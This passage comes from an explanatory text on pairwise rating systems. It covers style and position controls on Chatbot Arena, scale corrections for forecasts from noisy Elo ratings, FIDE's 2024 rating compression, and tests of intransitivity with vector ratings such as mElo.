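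An intercept fails if the effect, measured in rating points, changes with the rating gap. This would happen with a judge whose verdict depends on position only when the answers are hard to tell apart. The intercept would then correct too little for close pairs and too much for lopsided ones. Swapping the order handles such cases without assuming anything about how the effect varies. A sensible compromise is to randomise the order everywhere, swap a sample of pairs for each judge, and use an intercept for the rest only if the sample shows a similar effect for close and lopsided pairs.

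Human voters can favour a position too. In March 2026 Arena, the successor to Chatbot Arena, began turning 10% of its ordinary chats with a single model into comparisons of two randomly chosen models. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that voters favoured the answer on the left, and that models had an advantage if they came from the same organisation as the model that had produced the earlier conversation. Arena added a term for each effect to its Bradley–Terry fit. The position term applies only to these converted chats, much as home advantage applies only to matches with a home team.

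### Style control

The same device can handle differences between the answers themselves. In 2024 LMSYS, the group then running Chatbot Arena, introduced "style control", which adds four terms to the Bradley–Terry regression: the difference in answer length, and the differences in the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. The probability that the first answer wins becomes

L(D/s + γ₁ × length difference + γ₂ × header difference + …),

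with one coefficient γ for each feature. For home advantage, the extra column contains a 1 or a 0. Here it contains a measured difference, and the fit finds the coefficients and the ratings together. The ratings then estimate how the models would compare if their answers had the same length and formatting.

A later analysis, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, added controls for emotional tone and emoji. Its coefficients were 0.2381 for length and 0.0290 for headers, so one unit of the length feature was worth about 41 points on the chess scale and one unit of the header feature about 5. How the two compare in practice depends on how much each feature varies. With all the controls applied, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.7 rose.

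Length, unlike position, may be part of an answer's quality. A website can assign positions at random, so that they are unrelated to quality, but a model determines the length of its own answer, which may be longer because it covers a case the other missed. If users vote for it for that reason, a regression that includes length will credit some of the answer's quality to length and rate the model too low. If users are merely impressed by long answers, leaving length out of the regression will reward padding. Votes alone can't distinguish these explanations. Arena acknowledges in its account of *sentiment control* that the analysis is observational and that a positive tone may itself go along with better answers.

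An experiment could separate the two by having a model write longer and shorter versions of the same content and showing users one at random. Without such evidence, the ratings with and without style control suit different purposes. Someone choosing a chatbot to use with its default style may prefer the plain ratings, while a developer who can change the format with an instruction may learn more from the controlled ones.

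The coefficients also needn't carry over between uses. In August 2025 Arena found that style affected votes on search answers differently, and it made the ordinary Bradley–Terry ratings the default for search. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard that controls for loading time as well as length and formatting. Slow loading is not evidence about the quality of an answer's text, so the case for removing its effect is stronger than the case for removing the effect of length, unless the rating is meant to reflect the whole experience of using the system.

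## Turning ratings into predictions

The obvious way to forecast a game is to put the current ratings, with any home advantage, into the formula that the update uses. For the pair in the running example, on neutral ground, this gives the favourite a 64% chance of winning. Even when the Bradley–Terry model is correct, such forecasts tend to be too confident because the ratings contain errors.

### Why noisy ratings make forecasts too confident

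In the 30-player simulation from the discussion of step sizes, the true strengths have a standard deviation of 123 points. With K = 60, the rating errors have a standard deviation of about 72 points. Part of a large rating gap is therefore usually luck. Among pairs rated 200 points apart, the true gap averages 149 points.

Uncertainty about the true rating gap would affect the prediction even if the gap averaged 200 points. Suppose the gap is equally likely to be 100 or 300 points. The favourite's chance of winning is then either 64.0% or 84.9%, which average 74.5%. This is less than the 76.0% that the curve gives at 200 points, because the curve flattens as the gap grows.

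This is consistent with the earlier result that a player's predicted score is exactly right when averaged over opponents and time. Forecasts overestimate a player's score while the player is overrated and underestimate it while the player is underrated, and these errors cancel over a long period. But a forecast for a single game uses only the current rating gap, and large gaps are more often too large than too small.

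### Deriving the corrected scale

Szczecinski worked out how much to flatten the curve. The derivation uses v, the variance of each rating's error, which is about sK/2 in the long run, and V, the variance of the players' true strengths. It assumes that strengths and errors are normally distributed and independent of each other.

The true gap between two randomly chosen players then has a variance of 2V, and the errors add 2v to the variance of the rating gap. Only a share V/(V + v) of the variance in rating gaps is therefore real. Writing

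a = 1 + v/V,

that share is 1/a. Given a rating gap D, the true gap follows a normal distribution with mean D/a and variance 2v/a.

The next step is to average the winning probability over this distribution. The logistic curve has no simple formula for such an average, but the Gaussian curve does, and L(x/s) is close to Φ(x/(1.6s)). Φ(x/b) is the probability that a normally distributed error with standard deviation b is smaller than x. Adding a second, independent error with variance q² just replaces b with √(b² + q²). The average winning probability of the home side is therefore approximately

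Φ((D/a + ηs) / √((1.6s)² + 2v/a)).

Converting back to the logistic curve gives

probability of a home win = L(D/(βs) + η/c),

where

c = √(1 + 2v/(a × (1.6s)²)) and β = a × c.

β is the scale correction, the factor by which s is multiplied for prediction. It combines the shrinking of the gap, a, with the flattening from the remaining uncertainty, c. Home advantage is divided only by c, because it is a constant and not an estimate from noisy ratings.

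For the simulated competition, with a true η of 0.35, the formulas give:

| | K = 20 | K = 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Error variance v | 1,740 | 5,220 |
| Shrinking factor a | 1.11 | 1.34 |
| Flattening factor c | 1.02 | 1.05 |
| Scale correction β | 1.14 | 1.41 |
| Corrected η | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Chance of winning with a 100-point lead, neutral ground | 62% | 60% |
| Chance of winning with a 200-point lead, neutral ground | 73% | 69% |

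With K = 60, a 200-point lead therefore means a 69% chance of winning, not 76%. Most of the reduction comes from a, which shrinks the gap to 149 points and lowers the chance to 70%. Averaging over the remaining uncertainty lowers it by about one more percentage point.

The correction depends on the pool as well as on K. With K = 60, β would be only 1.15 if the true strengths had a standard deviation of 250 points, but about 2.5 if the standard deviation were 60 points. In the second case, most of the differences on the rating list would be noise. Once the ratings have settled, an organiser can estimate V, which can't be observed directly, by subtracting sK/2 from the variance of the published ratings.

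### Why the corrected curve doesn't belong in the update

If the curve is too steep, flattening it in the update doesn't make the forecasts less overconfident. The update moves ratings until actual and expected scores agree on average, so a flatter curve spreads the ratings further apart. If the organiser multiplies both s and K by 1.41, every rating gap, including its error, eventually grows by the same factor, and the forecasts remain as overconfident as before.

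Multiplying only s has the same effect as lowering K from 60 to about 43 on the old scale, which reduces the noise somewhat. The new ratings would still need a β of about 1.29, measured against the new s.

Szczecinski regards both curves as correct. The original curve gives the expected score when the true rating gap is known, and the flatter one gives it when the gap is between two noisy ratings. The formula used for prediction can therefore differ from the one used for ranking. Accounting for rating errors in the update itself requires a different algorithm, such as the Kalman filter described earlier.

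### Fitting the prediction model to past matches

The closed formulas need a value for V and assume that nothing is wrong with the ratings except noise. It is usually better to let past results determine the correction. The procedure is:

1. Run the rating system as usual and save both ratings as they stood before each match, along with the result and the venue.
2. Set aside the earliest matches, which mainly reflect the starting ratings.
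3. On the next block of matches, treat the saved ratings as fixed numbers and choose the scale, home advantage and draw parameter that maximise the log-likelihood.
4. Compute the log-score on later matches that played no part in the fit.

For wins and losses, the third step is a logistic regression with two coefficients, γ = 1/β for D/s and another for home advantage. Fitting γ and then inverting it is better than fitting β directly, because the log-likelihood is concave in γ but not in β. At the best fit, the differences between actual and predicted scores, each multiplied by its rating gap, add up to zero. If favourites with large leads keep scoring less than predicted, the fit lowers γ to bring the forecasts closer to the results.

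When draws are possible, Szczecinski uses Davidson's model for the forecasts, with x = D/(βs) + η and the draw parameter κ. There is also a shortcut that needs only the frequencies of wins, draws and losses:

κ = share of draws / √(share of home wins × share of away wins), and β = 1/(1 + κ/2).

The second formula is the earlier scale adjustment for Davidson's model, and it ignores noise. A similar formula turns the average home score into η. The shortcut is only approximate because it treats all matches as if the sides were nearly equal.

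The saved ratings should be as old as the ones the forecasts will use. Someone who predicts a whole season from its first-day ratings should fit the correction to predictions made the same way, because those ratings will be months out of date by the final match.

Changing β does not change the players' ranking or, on neutral ground, which player is the favourite. A forecaster who only counts correctly predicted winners would see no benefit from changing it.

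### Earlier versions of the idea

Football forecasters separated the two formulas well before 2026. Hvattum and Arntzen (2010), in *Using ELO ratings for match result prediction in association football*, took Elo ratings as given and used them as inputs to ordered logit regressions. A regression with the rating difference as its only input estimates a slope and two thresholds. The slope plays the same role as β, and the thresholds determine the home advantage and the frequency of draws. They compared their forecasts with those of six other methods, using betting returns as well as statistical measures. According to *The Betting Odds Rating System*, a later study of football forecasting, Hvattum and Arntzen's forecasts beat an approach based on ordered probit regression but did worse than betting odds.

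Ingram (2021), in *How to extend Elo*, derived a correction specifically for uncertainty about skills. It divides the rating gap by

√(1 + πσ²/(8s²)),

where σ² is the variance of the uncertainty about the true gap. This is Szczecinski's factor c with a set to 1. For K = 60 it comes to 1.07, which would lower the forecast for a 200-point gap from 76% only to 75%. Szczecinski objects that ignoring the spread of true skills is justified only if that spread is much larger than the errors.

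The objection applies more to ordinary Elo ratings than to Ingram's. In a Bayesian system, a rating is the average of the true strengths that are plausible given past results, so it has already been shrunk. An Elo rating is close to such an average only if K suits how fast players change. In the simulation, strengths are fixed and K stays at 60, so the ratings move far too much and a is needed. Ingram's best model had a log-score of 0.615 on two seasons of men's tennis, against 0.632 for Elo, but it also used margins of victory, playing surfaces and tournament levels, so the comparison doesn't test the correction.

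### Chess favourites who score too little

The largest body of evidence comes from chess. Sonas (2011), in *The Elo rating system*, analysed 1.54 million FIDE-rated games played between October 2007 and August 2010. Players with a 240-point lead scored about 76% instead of the expected 80%, as if their lead were only 200 points. Those with a 180-point lead scored about 70% instead of 73%, as if their lead were 150 points. This 6-to-5 ratio between actual and effective leads held throughout the data, and the logistic curve fitted well after Sonas divided all rating gaps by 1.2, which is β in the terms used here.

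Szczecinski cites this result (with a value of about 1.25) as a case of estimation noise that Sonas had not recognised. Noise probably explains only part of it, because even with K = 25, the largest value FIDE then used, the formula would give a β of only about 1.06 if the true strengths had a standard deviation of 250 points. FIDE's rule of treating any gap above 400 points as exactly 400 may also have contributed. Sonas found that heavy favourites scored well above the 92% expected under this rule, so they gained points that widened the gaps further.

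The discrepancy had grown by the time of *Compression and Calculation Improvements* (Sonas, 2024), a report on FIDE's ratings. Over the previous five years, favourites with a 200-point lead had scored 68% instead of the predicted 76%, which implies a β of about 1.5. FIDE had raised its largest K to 40 since then, but with the same assumed spread of strengths, even K = 40 for every player would give a β of only 1.10.

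Sonas attributes the fall of lower-rated players relative to the top of the list to new players whose first ratings were too low. These newcomers took points from established opponents, who became underrated and took points from others in turn. The history of first ratings supports this. From 2010 to 2013, 46% of new players started between 1600 and 1899. In later years the most common first ratings were between 1000 and 1199, and players who started there gained points fastest in their first 15 games.

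Sonas had also considered changing the expected-score table and concluded that it wouldn't help. In March 2024, FIDE instead changed the ratings. For every player rated below 2000, it multiplied the gap to 2000 by 0.6, so a player rated 1000 moved to 1400. The pair in our running example, rated 1600 and 1500, would have moved to 1760 and 1700. FIDE also began adding two imaginary draws against 1800-rated opponents when calculating a player's first rating. In a simulation of games from 2022 and 2023, the compression removed about two thirds of the discrepancy.

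A forecaster could have divided the gaps by β without changing the rating list. FIDE had a further reason to change the list, because the old gaps were unfair to players. With K = 20, a player who met ten opponents rated 200 points lower could expect to lose about 16 points.

FIDE's table gives only an expected score, so forecasting chess results still takes a separate formula. Milvang (2024), in *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations*, fitted one to 7.67 million games played from January 2016 to April 2023, after adjusting the older ratings for the compression. The formula uses one logistic curve for the probability of a White win and another for a Black win, and the remaining probability is that of a draw. Both White's advantage and the frequency of draws rise with the players' average rating. If the running pair take White equally often, the favourite wins 55% of games, draws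 18% and loses 26%, for an expected score of 0.645.

Milvang's curves use a constant of 370, where FIDE's formula uses 400. Separate estimates for different rating levels ranged from 320 to 444, and Milvang calls the meaning of this constant the mystery of the work. It is less mysterious if the fitted constant reflects everything that makes rating gaps too wide or too narrow, along with the effect of draws on the curve.

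### Testing the correction on wins and losses

Szczecinski first tested the correction on the simulated competition without draws, using 2,000 matches after the ratings had settled and repeating the simulation 200 times. The ranking formula used the correct home advantage, so noise was the only problem.

| K | β from the formula | β fitted to results | Log-score, no correction | Log-score, fitted |
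|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.14 | 1.13 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| 60 | 1.41 | 1.45 | 0.62 | 0.60 |

The paper prints 1.10 and 1.40 for the formula, but its equation gives 1.14 and 1.41. The formula does well here, and most of the small difference at K = 60 comes from the approximate error variance. Using the variance observed in the simulation, 5,807 instead of 5,220, would give a β of 1.46.

At K = 20 the correction has no visible benefit. The gain is about 0.001 for K = 20 and 0.01 for K = 60 by a rough calculation from the formulas, so rounding probably makes the gain at K = 60 look larger than it is. The fit used the same matches that Szczecinski scored, but two parameters can't overfit 2,000 matches by much.

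### Testing it with draws

In the second simulation, the same 30 players could also draw, with a true κ of 0.67 and a true η of 0.35. The update counted draws as half a point and ignored home advantage. Szczecinski discarded the first 4,000 matches, fitted the prediction model on the next 4,000 and scored forecasts on the 4,000 after that.

The third test used FIFA's ratings and 5,719 matches between men's national teams from June 2018 to July 2024. The fit used 2,000 matches from November 2020 to November 2022, and the scores are for later matches.

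Each test started from a forecast that takes the update's implied draw model literally, with a 50% chance of a draw between equals and no home advantage. The following rows improve on it one step at a time:

| Forecast | Simulation, K = 20 | Simulation, K = 60 | FIFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implied draw model | 1.118 | 1.161 | 0.998 |
| κ and β from the shortcut | 0.999 | 1.026 | 0.904 |
| Home advantage added | 0.990 | 1.017 | 0.894 |
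| β fitted to results | 0.989 | 1.004 | 0.893 |
| All parameters fitted together | 0.987 | 1.003 | 0.891 |
| Update with the correct draw model and η | 0.984 | 0.997 | – |
| True strengths and parameters | 0.976 | 0.976 | – |

The last row is a floor. Even a forecaster who knew every player's strength would average 0.976, because the results themselves are random.

Overall, the log-score fell from 1.118 to 0.987 in the simulation with K = 20 and from 0.998 to 0.891 for FIFA. These gains are measured from a very poor starting forecast, which Szczecinski calls a straw man. In both simulations it scores worse than giving each result a probability of one third, which scores 1.099.

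Replacing the implied draw model accounts for 0.119 of the 0.131 total gain at K = 20, and for 0.094 of 0.107 in the FIFA test. Home advantage adds about 0.01 each time. Fitting β separately to correct for noise adds 0.001 at K = 20 and 0.013 at K = 60. It also adds 0.001 in the FIFA test, but there it corrects for something else. β is the most important parameter only at K = 60, and only after the draw rate has been corrected, although Szczecinski calls it the most important without those conditions.

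For the running pair on neutral ground, the fully fitted model from the K = 20 simulation gives the favourite a 50% chance of winning, 24% of drawing and 26% of losing. The implied draw model gives 41%, 46% and 13%. The difference comes much more from changing the 50% draw rate than from the small reduction in expected score.

Improving the rating update makes predictions only slightly better. Updating the ratings with the correct draw model and home advantage improved the log-score by only 0.003 at K = 20 and 0.006 at K = 60, compared with using ordinary Elo ratings in a fully fitted prediction model. Szczecinski concludes that the gains reported in two earlier papers, including the FIFA study with Roatis, came mostly from better prediction formulas and much less from changes to the rating algorithm.

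Refitting can't recover information that noise has destroyed, though. At K = 60, the best forecast from Elo ratings scored 1.003. Lowering K to 20 improved that to 0.987, a larger gain than correcting β gave at K = 60. If forecasts matter and strengths are stable, it makes sense to reduce K first and then correct the scale.

### When the ratings are too close together

Rating gaps can also be too small. If all players start with the same rating, the gaps are at first much smaller than the true ones, and favourites win more often than the formula implies. The best-fitting β then falls, which widens the gaps used for prediction. The closed formula for β doesn't cover this case because it assumes the ratings have settled.

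Szczecinski found that FIFA's rating gaps were too small for good forecasts. With κ at 0.56, the shortcut gives a β of 0.783, which would be right if the ratings had no errors. Errors should have made the fitted β higher, but it was 0.541. Good forecasts would therefore require multiplying FIFA's rating gaps by 0.783/0.541, or about 1.45. A 100-point lead was worth an expected score of about 0.635, compared with 0.595 under FIFA's formula.

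The schedule makes slow convergence plausible. FIFA's K ranges from 5 for some friendlies to 60 for the last rounds of a World Cup. One time constant on FIFA's scale is about 42 matches for a team that plays only World Cup qualifiers (K = 25) and about 104 for one that plays only ordinary friendlies (K = 10). Over the six years, teams played an average of about 54 matches each. Szczecinski calculated that no team had completed one time constant by 2020. By 2024, 80% of teams had not completed one, and 98% had not completed two. Weak teams' ratings converge most slowly because those teams rarely reach the tournaments with large K.

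In 2018, FIFA took the teams' starting ratings from its previous ranking. These were apparently too close together, since the ratings visibly spread out in the following years. Szczecinski and Roatis had already found a sign of this in the matches up to October 2021. They looked for the steps that gave the smallest squared error in the expected score. Multiplying all of FIFA's steps by 2.4 lowered the average squared error from 0.1295 to 0.1262, and so did using K = 55 for every match. They warned that small steps might still be better after convergence, and the later data don't settle this.

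β can also be tracked over time. After each match, Szczecinski adjusted γ by a small step along the slope of the log-likelihood, averaged over the last 100 matches. For the later period this gave an average β of 0.596, closer to the baseline than the 0.541 from the earlier block, as one would expect if the ratings were slowly spreading towards the right gaps. It also explains why fitting β gained so little in the FIFA test. By the time of the test matches, the value from the earlier block was already out of date. The tracked version scored 0.891, as good as the full fit.

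### Reading the fitted scale

A fitted β is meaningful only relative to the value it would have if the ratings had no errors. With only wins and losses, this baseline is 1. When draws count as half a point in the update and the forecasts come from Davidson's model, it is approximately 1/(1 + κ/2), or 0.75 for κ = 0.67 and 0.67 for κ = 1. In the K = 20 simulation with draws, for example, β was 0.86 and the baseline was 0.75, so the gaps were about 14% too wide. Comparing β with 1 would wrongly suggest that they were too small.

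| β divided by its baseline | Rating gaps | Possible causes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well above 1 | Too wide | Large K, players of similar strength, underrated newcomers | 1.45 in the simulation with K = 60 and no draws |
| Close to 1 | About right for forecasting | Small errors, or noise and slow convergence that cancel out | 1.13 in the simulation with K = 20 and no draws |
| Well below 1 | Too narrow | Too few matches, small K, starting ratings too close together | 0.69 for FIFA |

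β alone isn't enough to distinguish between the causes in the table. Noise and underrated newcomers both raise β, but a smaller K would help only with the noise. In FIDE's case, it would have made newcomers' ratings correct even more slowly. It also helps to count how many time constants each player has completed and to fit β separately for newcomers and established players.

β is also hard to measure in a small league. In the simulations without draws, estimates from 2,000 matches typically varied by 0.04 or 0.05 from one run to the next. With 300 matches, the variation would be 0.1 or more, so a fitted value of 1.1 would be weak evidence that the gaps are too wide.

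## Testing whether one number per player fits the results

A scale correction stretches or shrinks every rating gap by the same factor. It can't correct the predictions for a player who beats most opponents but keeps losing to one style of play, because no single rating describes such a player. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that, given the two players' strengths, nothing else about the pairing helps predict who wins. Anyone with enough results can test this assumption.

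### Adding features that should be useless

The logistic regression has one column for every player. To test the Bradley–Terry model, one adds a few columns with other information about each game and refits the regression. If the model holds, the true coefficients of the new columns are zero, and the columns improve the fit only by matching random noise. With two such columns and many games, the log-likelihood rises by more than 3.0 in only 5% of cases. The p-value is the probability of an improvement at least as large as the observed one if the model is true.

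The new features must not contain information from the results they help predict, so Tang, Wang and Jin (2025), in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, split each of eight datasets at random. They calculated the features from one half of the games and ran the test on the other half.

| Dataset | Competitors | Games per competitor | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renju (a form of five in a row) | 5,000 | 50 | below 10⁻¹⁰ |
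| Online chess | 185,000 | 125 | below 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Professional tennis | 7,000 | 53 | below 10⁻⁴ |
| Scrabble | 15,000 | 201 | below 10⁻¹⁰ |
| StarCraft | 22,000 | 39 | below 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Online Go | 426,000 | 60 | below 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Chatbot Arena | 129 | 23,157 | 0.001 |
| Hearthstone (types of card deck) | 27 | 4,626 | below 10⁻⁴ |

Tang and colleagues rejected the model for all eight datasets, but used different features for two of them. They first used the two players' ratings from the other half of the games as separate features, which was not enough to reject the model for Chatbot Arena or Hearthstone. For those two, they gave each competitor i two numbers, u_i and v_i, and used the products u_i v_j and u_j v_i as features. Unlike a single rating, such products can represent cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

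The rejections for Arena and Hearthstone are more convincing than the other six. Write a_i for player i's rating from the first half. With coefficients α₁ and α₂, the first pair of features adds

α₁a_i + α₂a_j = ½(α₁ − α₂)(a_i − a_j) + ½(α₁ + α₂)(a_i + a_j)

to the log-odds. The term with the difference only shifts the players' strengths, which the regression already fits freely. The term with the sum favours whichever player comes first in the data, and Tang and colleagues had shuffled that order at random to remove any first-move advantage. Neither term should therefore improve the fit much, even if the Bradley–Terry model is false. The tiny p-values may come from somewhere else, for example from a numerical fit that stopped short of its maximum. This can easily happen with hundreds of thousands of players, some of whom have lost every game.

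A further test in the same paper avoids this problem by using each player's running Elo rating just before the game. With a natural step of 0.08 (a K of about 14), the test rejected the model for all eight datasets. With a step of 0.01, it did not reject the model for Renju (p = 0.23) or StarCraft (p = 0.12). But running ratings also reflect players' improvement or decline, so a rejection may mean only that strengths changed over the years.

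A small p-value also shows only that the results depart from the model. With 12.9 million games of Go, a test would detect even a departure too small to matter to any forecaster.

### Why simple ratings still predict well

Tang and colleagues also compared five methods on the same data, with each forecast using only earlier games. These are the log-scores, with the datasets in order from the fewest games per competitor to the most:

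| Dataset | Elo | TrueSkill | Glicko | Vector rating | Win rate per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft | 0.5713 | 0.5828 | 0.5689 | 0.5832 | 0.6753 |
| Renju | 0.6039 | 0.5995 | 0.6100 | 0.6109 | 0.6688 |
| Tennis | 0.6242 | 0.6209 | 0.6232 | 0.6365 | 0.6820 |
| Go | 0.6443 | 0.6321 | 0.6375 | 0.6372 | – |
| Chess | 0.6391 | 0.6308 | 0.6349 | 0.6387 | – |
| Scrabble | 0.6730 | 0.6756 | 0.6766 | 0.6787 | 0.6894 |
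| Hearthstone | 0.6898 | 0.6894 | 0.6893 | 0.6847 | 0.6853 |
| Chatbot Arena | 0.6607 | 0.6611 | 0.6602 | 0.6611 | 0.6619 |

The vector rating gives each player several numbers, and the last method records how often each player has beaten each opponent. Both can represent cycles, but Elo, Glicko or TrueSkill did best on seven of the eight datasets, and the vector rating did best on the other, Hearthstone. On Arena the five methods differ by at most 0.0017. Plain Elo came first only on Scrabble. On chess and Go it did slightly worse than the vector rating, although the paper's text reports the opposite. Only TrueSkill, which also keeps an uncertainty for each player, beat the vector rating on both.

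To explain how a model that fails its test can predict so well, Tang and colleagues divide the total loss into two parts:

total loss = loss of the best fixed ratings in hindsight + regret.

The fixed ratings that best fit all the results in hindsight give the lowest loss that one fixed number per player can achieve on this record. Regret is the extra loss from having to learn the ratings as the results arrive. A model with more parameters can lower the best loss in hindsight, but it tends to increase regret because there is more to learn.

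Elo's regret per game has a guaranteed upper bound because each update is a gradient step on a convex loss. If N players play T games, the ratings stay within a fixed range, and the step size at game t is proportional to √(N/t), then a standard theorem on gradient steps shows that the regret per game is at most a constant times √(N/T). Quadrupling the number of games per player halves this bound. The bound holds for any sequence of results, whether or not the Bradley–Terry model produced them.

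The limit is very loose, though. Tang and colleagues assume that ratings stay within 5 natural units of the centre, or about 870 points, which makes the constant about 21. For the chess dataset this gives a limit of 2.7 per game, while a coin-flip forecast loses only 0.693. The theorem explains how regret per game shrinks as games accumulate, but it can't by itself account for good forecasts after 125 games per player. If players change a great deal, even the best fixed ratings may forecast poorly, so low regret wouldn't mean the forecasts were good.

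It also doesn't directly cover Elo ratings as chess federations run them, because the federations keep K constant and don't confine ratings to fixed bounds. Near an even match, an error of x natural units in the rating gap raises the expected log-score by about x²/8. By the earlier formula for noise, x² averages K/s, so a constant K permanently raises the expected log-score by about K/(8s) per game, or 0.014 for K = 20. Tang and colleagues used a shrinking step in their experiments.

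A rough calculation shows why the number of games per player matters so much. By a standard approximation, each number that a model has to estimate from T games worsens its log-score on new games by about 1/(2T). One additional number for each of N players therefore costs N/(2T), which is 1 divided by the number of games per player. At 50 games each, this is 0.02, more than most of the differences in the table. At Hearthstone's 4,626 games, it is 0.0002, and the vector rating's advantage over Elo was 0.005. (Methods that update after each game usually pay more than this.)

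Forecasting each pair's games from that pair's past win rate is the extreme case. The Scrabble data contain 1.5 million games but about 118 million possible pairs, so most pairs have never met and the method has to forecast 50% for them. Arena has only 8,256 pairs and about 180 votes for each, so this method does almost as well as Elo there.

Tang and colleagues confirmed the pattern in simulations of 100,000 games, with win probabilities that followed an order of strength but not the Bradley–Terry formula. With 1,000 players and 200 games each, Elo predicted well, while the richer methods had too little data to fit their extra parameters accurately. With 100 players and 2,000 games each, the richer methods had enough data to benefit from their flexibility. The same happened when they cut the Go data down to 480 frequent players with about 2,150 games each, and the vector rating predicted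 better than Elo. Arena is an exception, because even the vector ratings that fit best in hindsight hardly improve on the best single ratings.

Football has far fewer games, but extra structure can help there too. Király and Qian describe Elo as a baseline that has been hard to beat for 50 years. But they report that a richer family of models, which can also use other information about the teams, gave Premier League forecasts close in quality to betting odds.

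### Players can have an order without fitting the model

Someone who only wants a ranking may not care about the exact probabilities. The question is then whether the players have a true order at all, and there are two common definitions of one. Under weak stochastic transitivity, the higher player in the order wins at least half of the games against any lower player. Strong stochastic transitivity also requires the higher player to do at least as well as the lower one against every third opponent. Four possible patterns among three players show the difference:

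| Pattern | A beats B | B beats C | A beats C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 60% | 60% | 69% |
| Strongly transitive, but not Bradley–Terry | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Weakly but not strongly transitive | 60% | 88% | 60% |
| Cyclic | 60% | 60% | 40% |

In the third row, A beats both of the others more often than not, but B is much better at beating C.

Strong transitivity holds in any model where the chance of winning rises with the difference between two fixed strengths, whether the curve is logistic, Gaussian or something else. If results violate it, changing the curve won't make the model fit. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested strong transitivity in language models choosing between pairs of options, such as outcomes of moral dilemmas, and rejected it in nearly all cases. Controlling for the order and labelling of the options did not remove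 the violations.

If everyone meets everyone else equally often, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry ratings rank players by average win rate. At the best fit, each player's actual points total equals their expected total. An imaginary game against oneself adds half a point to both totals and gives every player the same list of opponents. The expected total is then the same increasing function of rating for every player, so a higher average win rate means a higher rating.

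Under strong transitivity this gives the true order, because a higher player does at least as well against everybody. Under weak transitivity it may not, as in the third row of the table, where A averages 60% and B averages 64%. The best-fitting ratings put B about 21 points above A, although A wins 60% of their meetings. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, constructed this example to show how human judgements can mislead. If people easily notice what separates B from C but overlook what makes A better, A's share of the votes will be too close to 50%, and the fit will put B first.

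### Who plays whom can change the order

Real opponents don't meet at random. In seven of the eight datasets, strong players tended to meet strong opponents, with correlations between the opponents' ratings from 0.19 in tennis to 0.57 in Scrabble. Tang and colleagues give an example in which selective pairing reverses a true order. Five players have the following chances of beating one another, in percent:

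| Player | against 1 | against 2 | against 3 | against 4 | against 5 | Fitted rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 99 | 99 | 99 | 99 | 952 |
| 2 | 1 | – | 60 | 70 | 99 | 154 |
| 3 | 1 | 40 | – | 60 | 99 | 798 |
| 4 | 1 | 30 | 40 | – | 51 | 7 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 49 | – | 0 |

The players are strongly transitive in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and the fitted ratings would recover this order if every pair played equally often. Suppose instead that the only games are 1 against 2, 2 against 4, 4 against 5, and 3 against 5. The last column shows the ratings, in chess points above player 5, that fit an unlimited number of these games.

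These ratings follow from the four pairings one at a time. Player 4 wins 51% of games against player 5, which gives a 7-point lead. Player 2 wins 70% against player 4, which adds 147 points, for a lead of 154 over player 5. Player 3 meets only player 5 and wins 99%, for a lead of 798. Player 3 is therefore rated 644 points above player 2, and the formula gives player 3 a 98% chance of beating player 2, although player 2 would win 60% of their games. The prediction is wrong because player 5 nearly matches player 4 but loses heavily to everyone else, and player 3 gets full credit for beating player 5.

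Confidence intervals don't protect against problems caused by the schedule, because they measure how much the ratings would vary with other games from the same schedule. When Tang and colleagues simulated 10,000 such games and resampled them, player 3's interval ran from about 726 to 813 points and player 2's from 125 to 203.

A test of fit would not help either, because the four pairings form a chain without a loop, so the ratings reproduce all four observed win rates exactly. Results can contradict the Bradley–Terry model only if some of the pairings form a loop.

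*Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024) uses the name "Elotope" for the set of all final ratings that different pairings could produce from the same win probabilities. The set is a single point if the log-odds are exact differences between ratings, and it grows as the results become more cyclic.

### Cycles and vector ratings

In rock-paper-scissors, rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper, and paper beats rock. When all three meet equally often, each wins half of its games, so they get the same rating and the formula forecasts 50% for every game, even though each outcome is certain. No other set of ratings can represent the cycle, because rock would have to be rated above scissors, scissors above paper, and paper above rock.

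In general, single ratings fit a set of win probabilities exactly only if the log-odds add up to zero around every loop of players. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, used this condition to develop multidimensional Elo, or mElo. In its simplest form, each player has an ordinary rating r, in natural units, and two further numbers, a and b. The log-odds of i beating j are

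(r_i − r_j) + (a_i b_j − b_i a_j).

The second bracket changes sign when the players swap places, as log-odds must. The model can represent rock-paper-scissors with every r at zero and the three choices spaced evenly around a circle, with (a, b) equal to (2, 0) for rock, (−1, 1.73) for scissors and (−1, −1.73) for paper. Rock against scissors then has log-odds of 2 × 1.73 − 0 × (−1) = 3.46, which gives rock a 97% chance of winning. Scissors against paper and paper against rock give the same value.

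Balduzzi and colleagues applied the method to the results of eight Go programs, seven of them versions of DeepMind's AlphaGo. Three programs formed a cycle:

| Pairing | Observed | Elo | mElo |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo with value network beats AlphaGo with policy network | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| AlphaGo with policy network beats Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen beats AlphaGo with value network | 60% | 42% | 55% |

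Elo picks the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings. The comparison makes mElo look somewhat better than it is, because a model with 24 numbers should closely fit the 28 win rates among eight programs.

The "disc rating" described in *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (2023) is another vector rating that uses the same idea. It gives each player two scores, one for skill and one for consistency. Cycles also occur outside toy games. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) cites examples from the video games Age of Empires II, StarCraft II and Dota 2.

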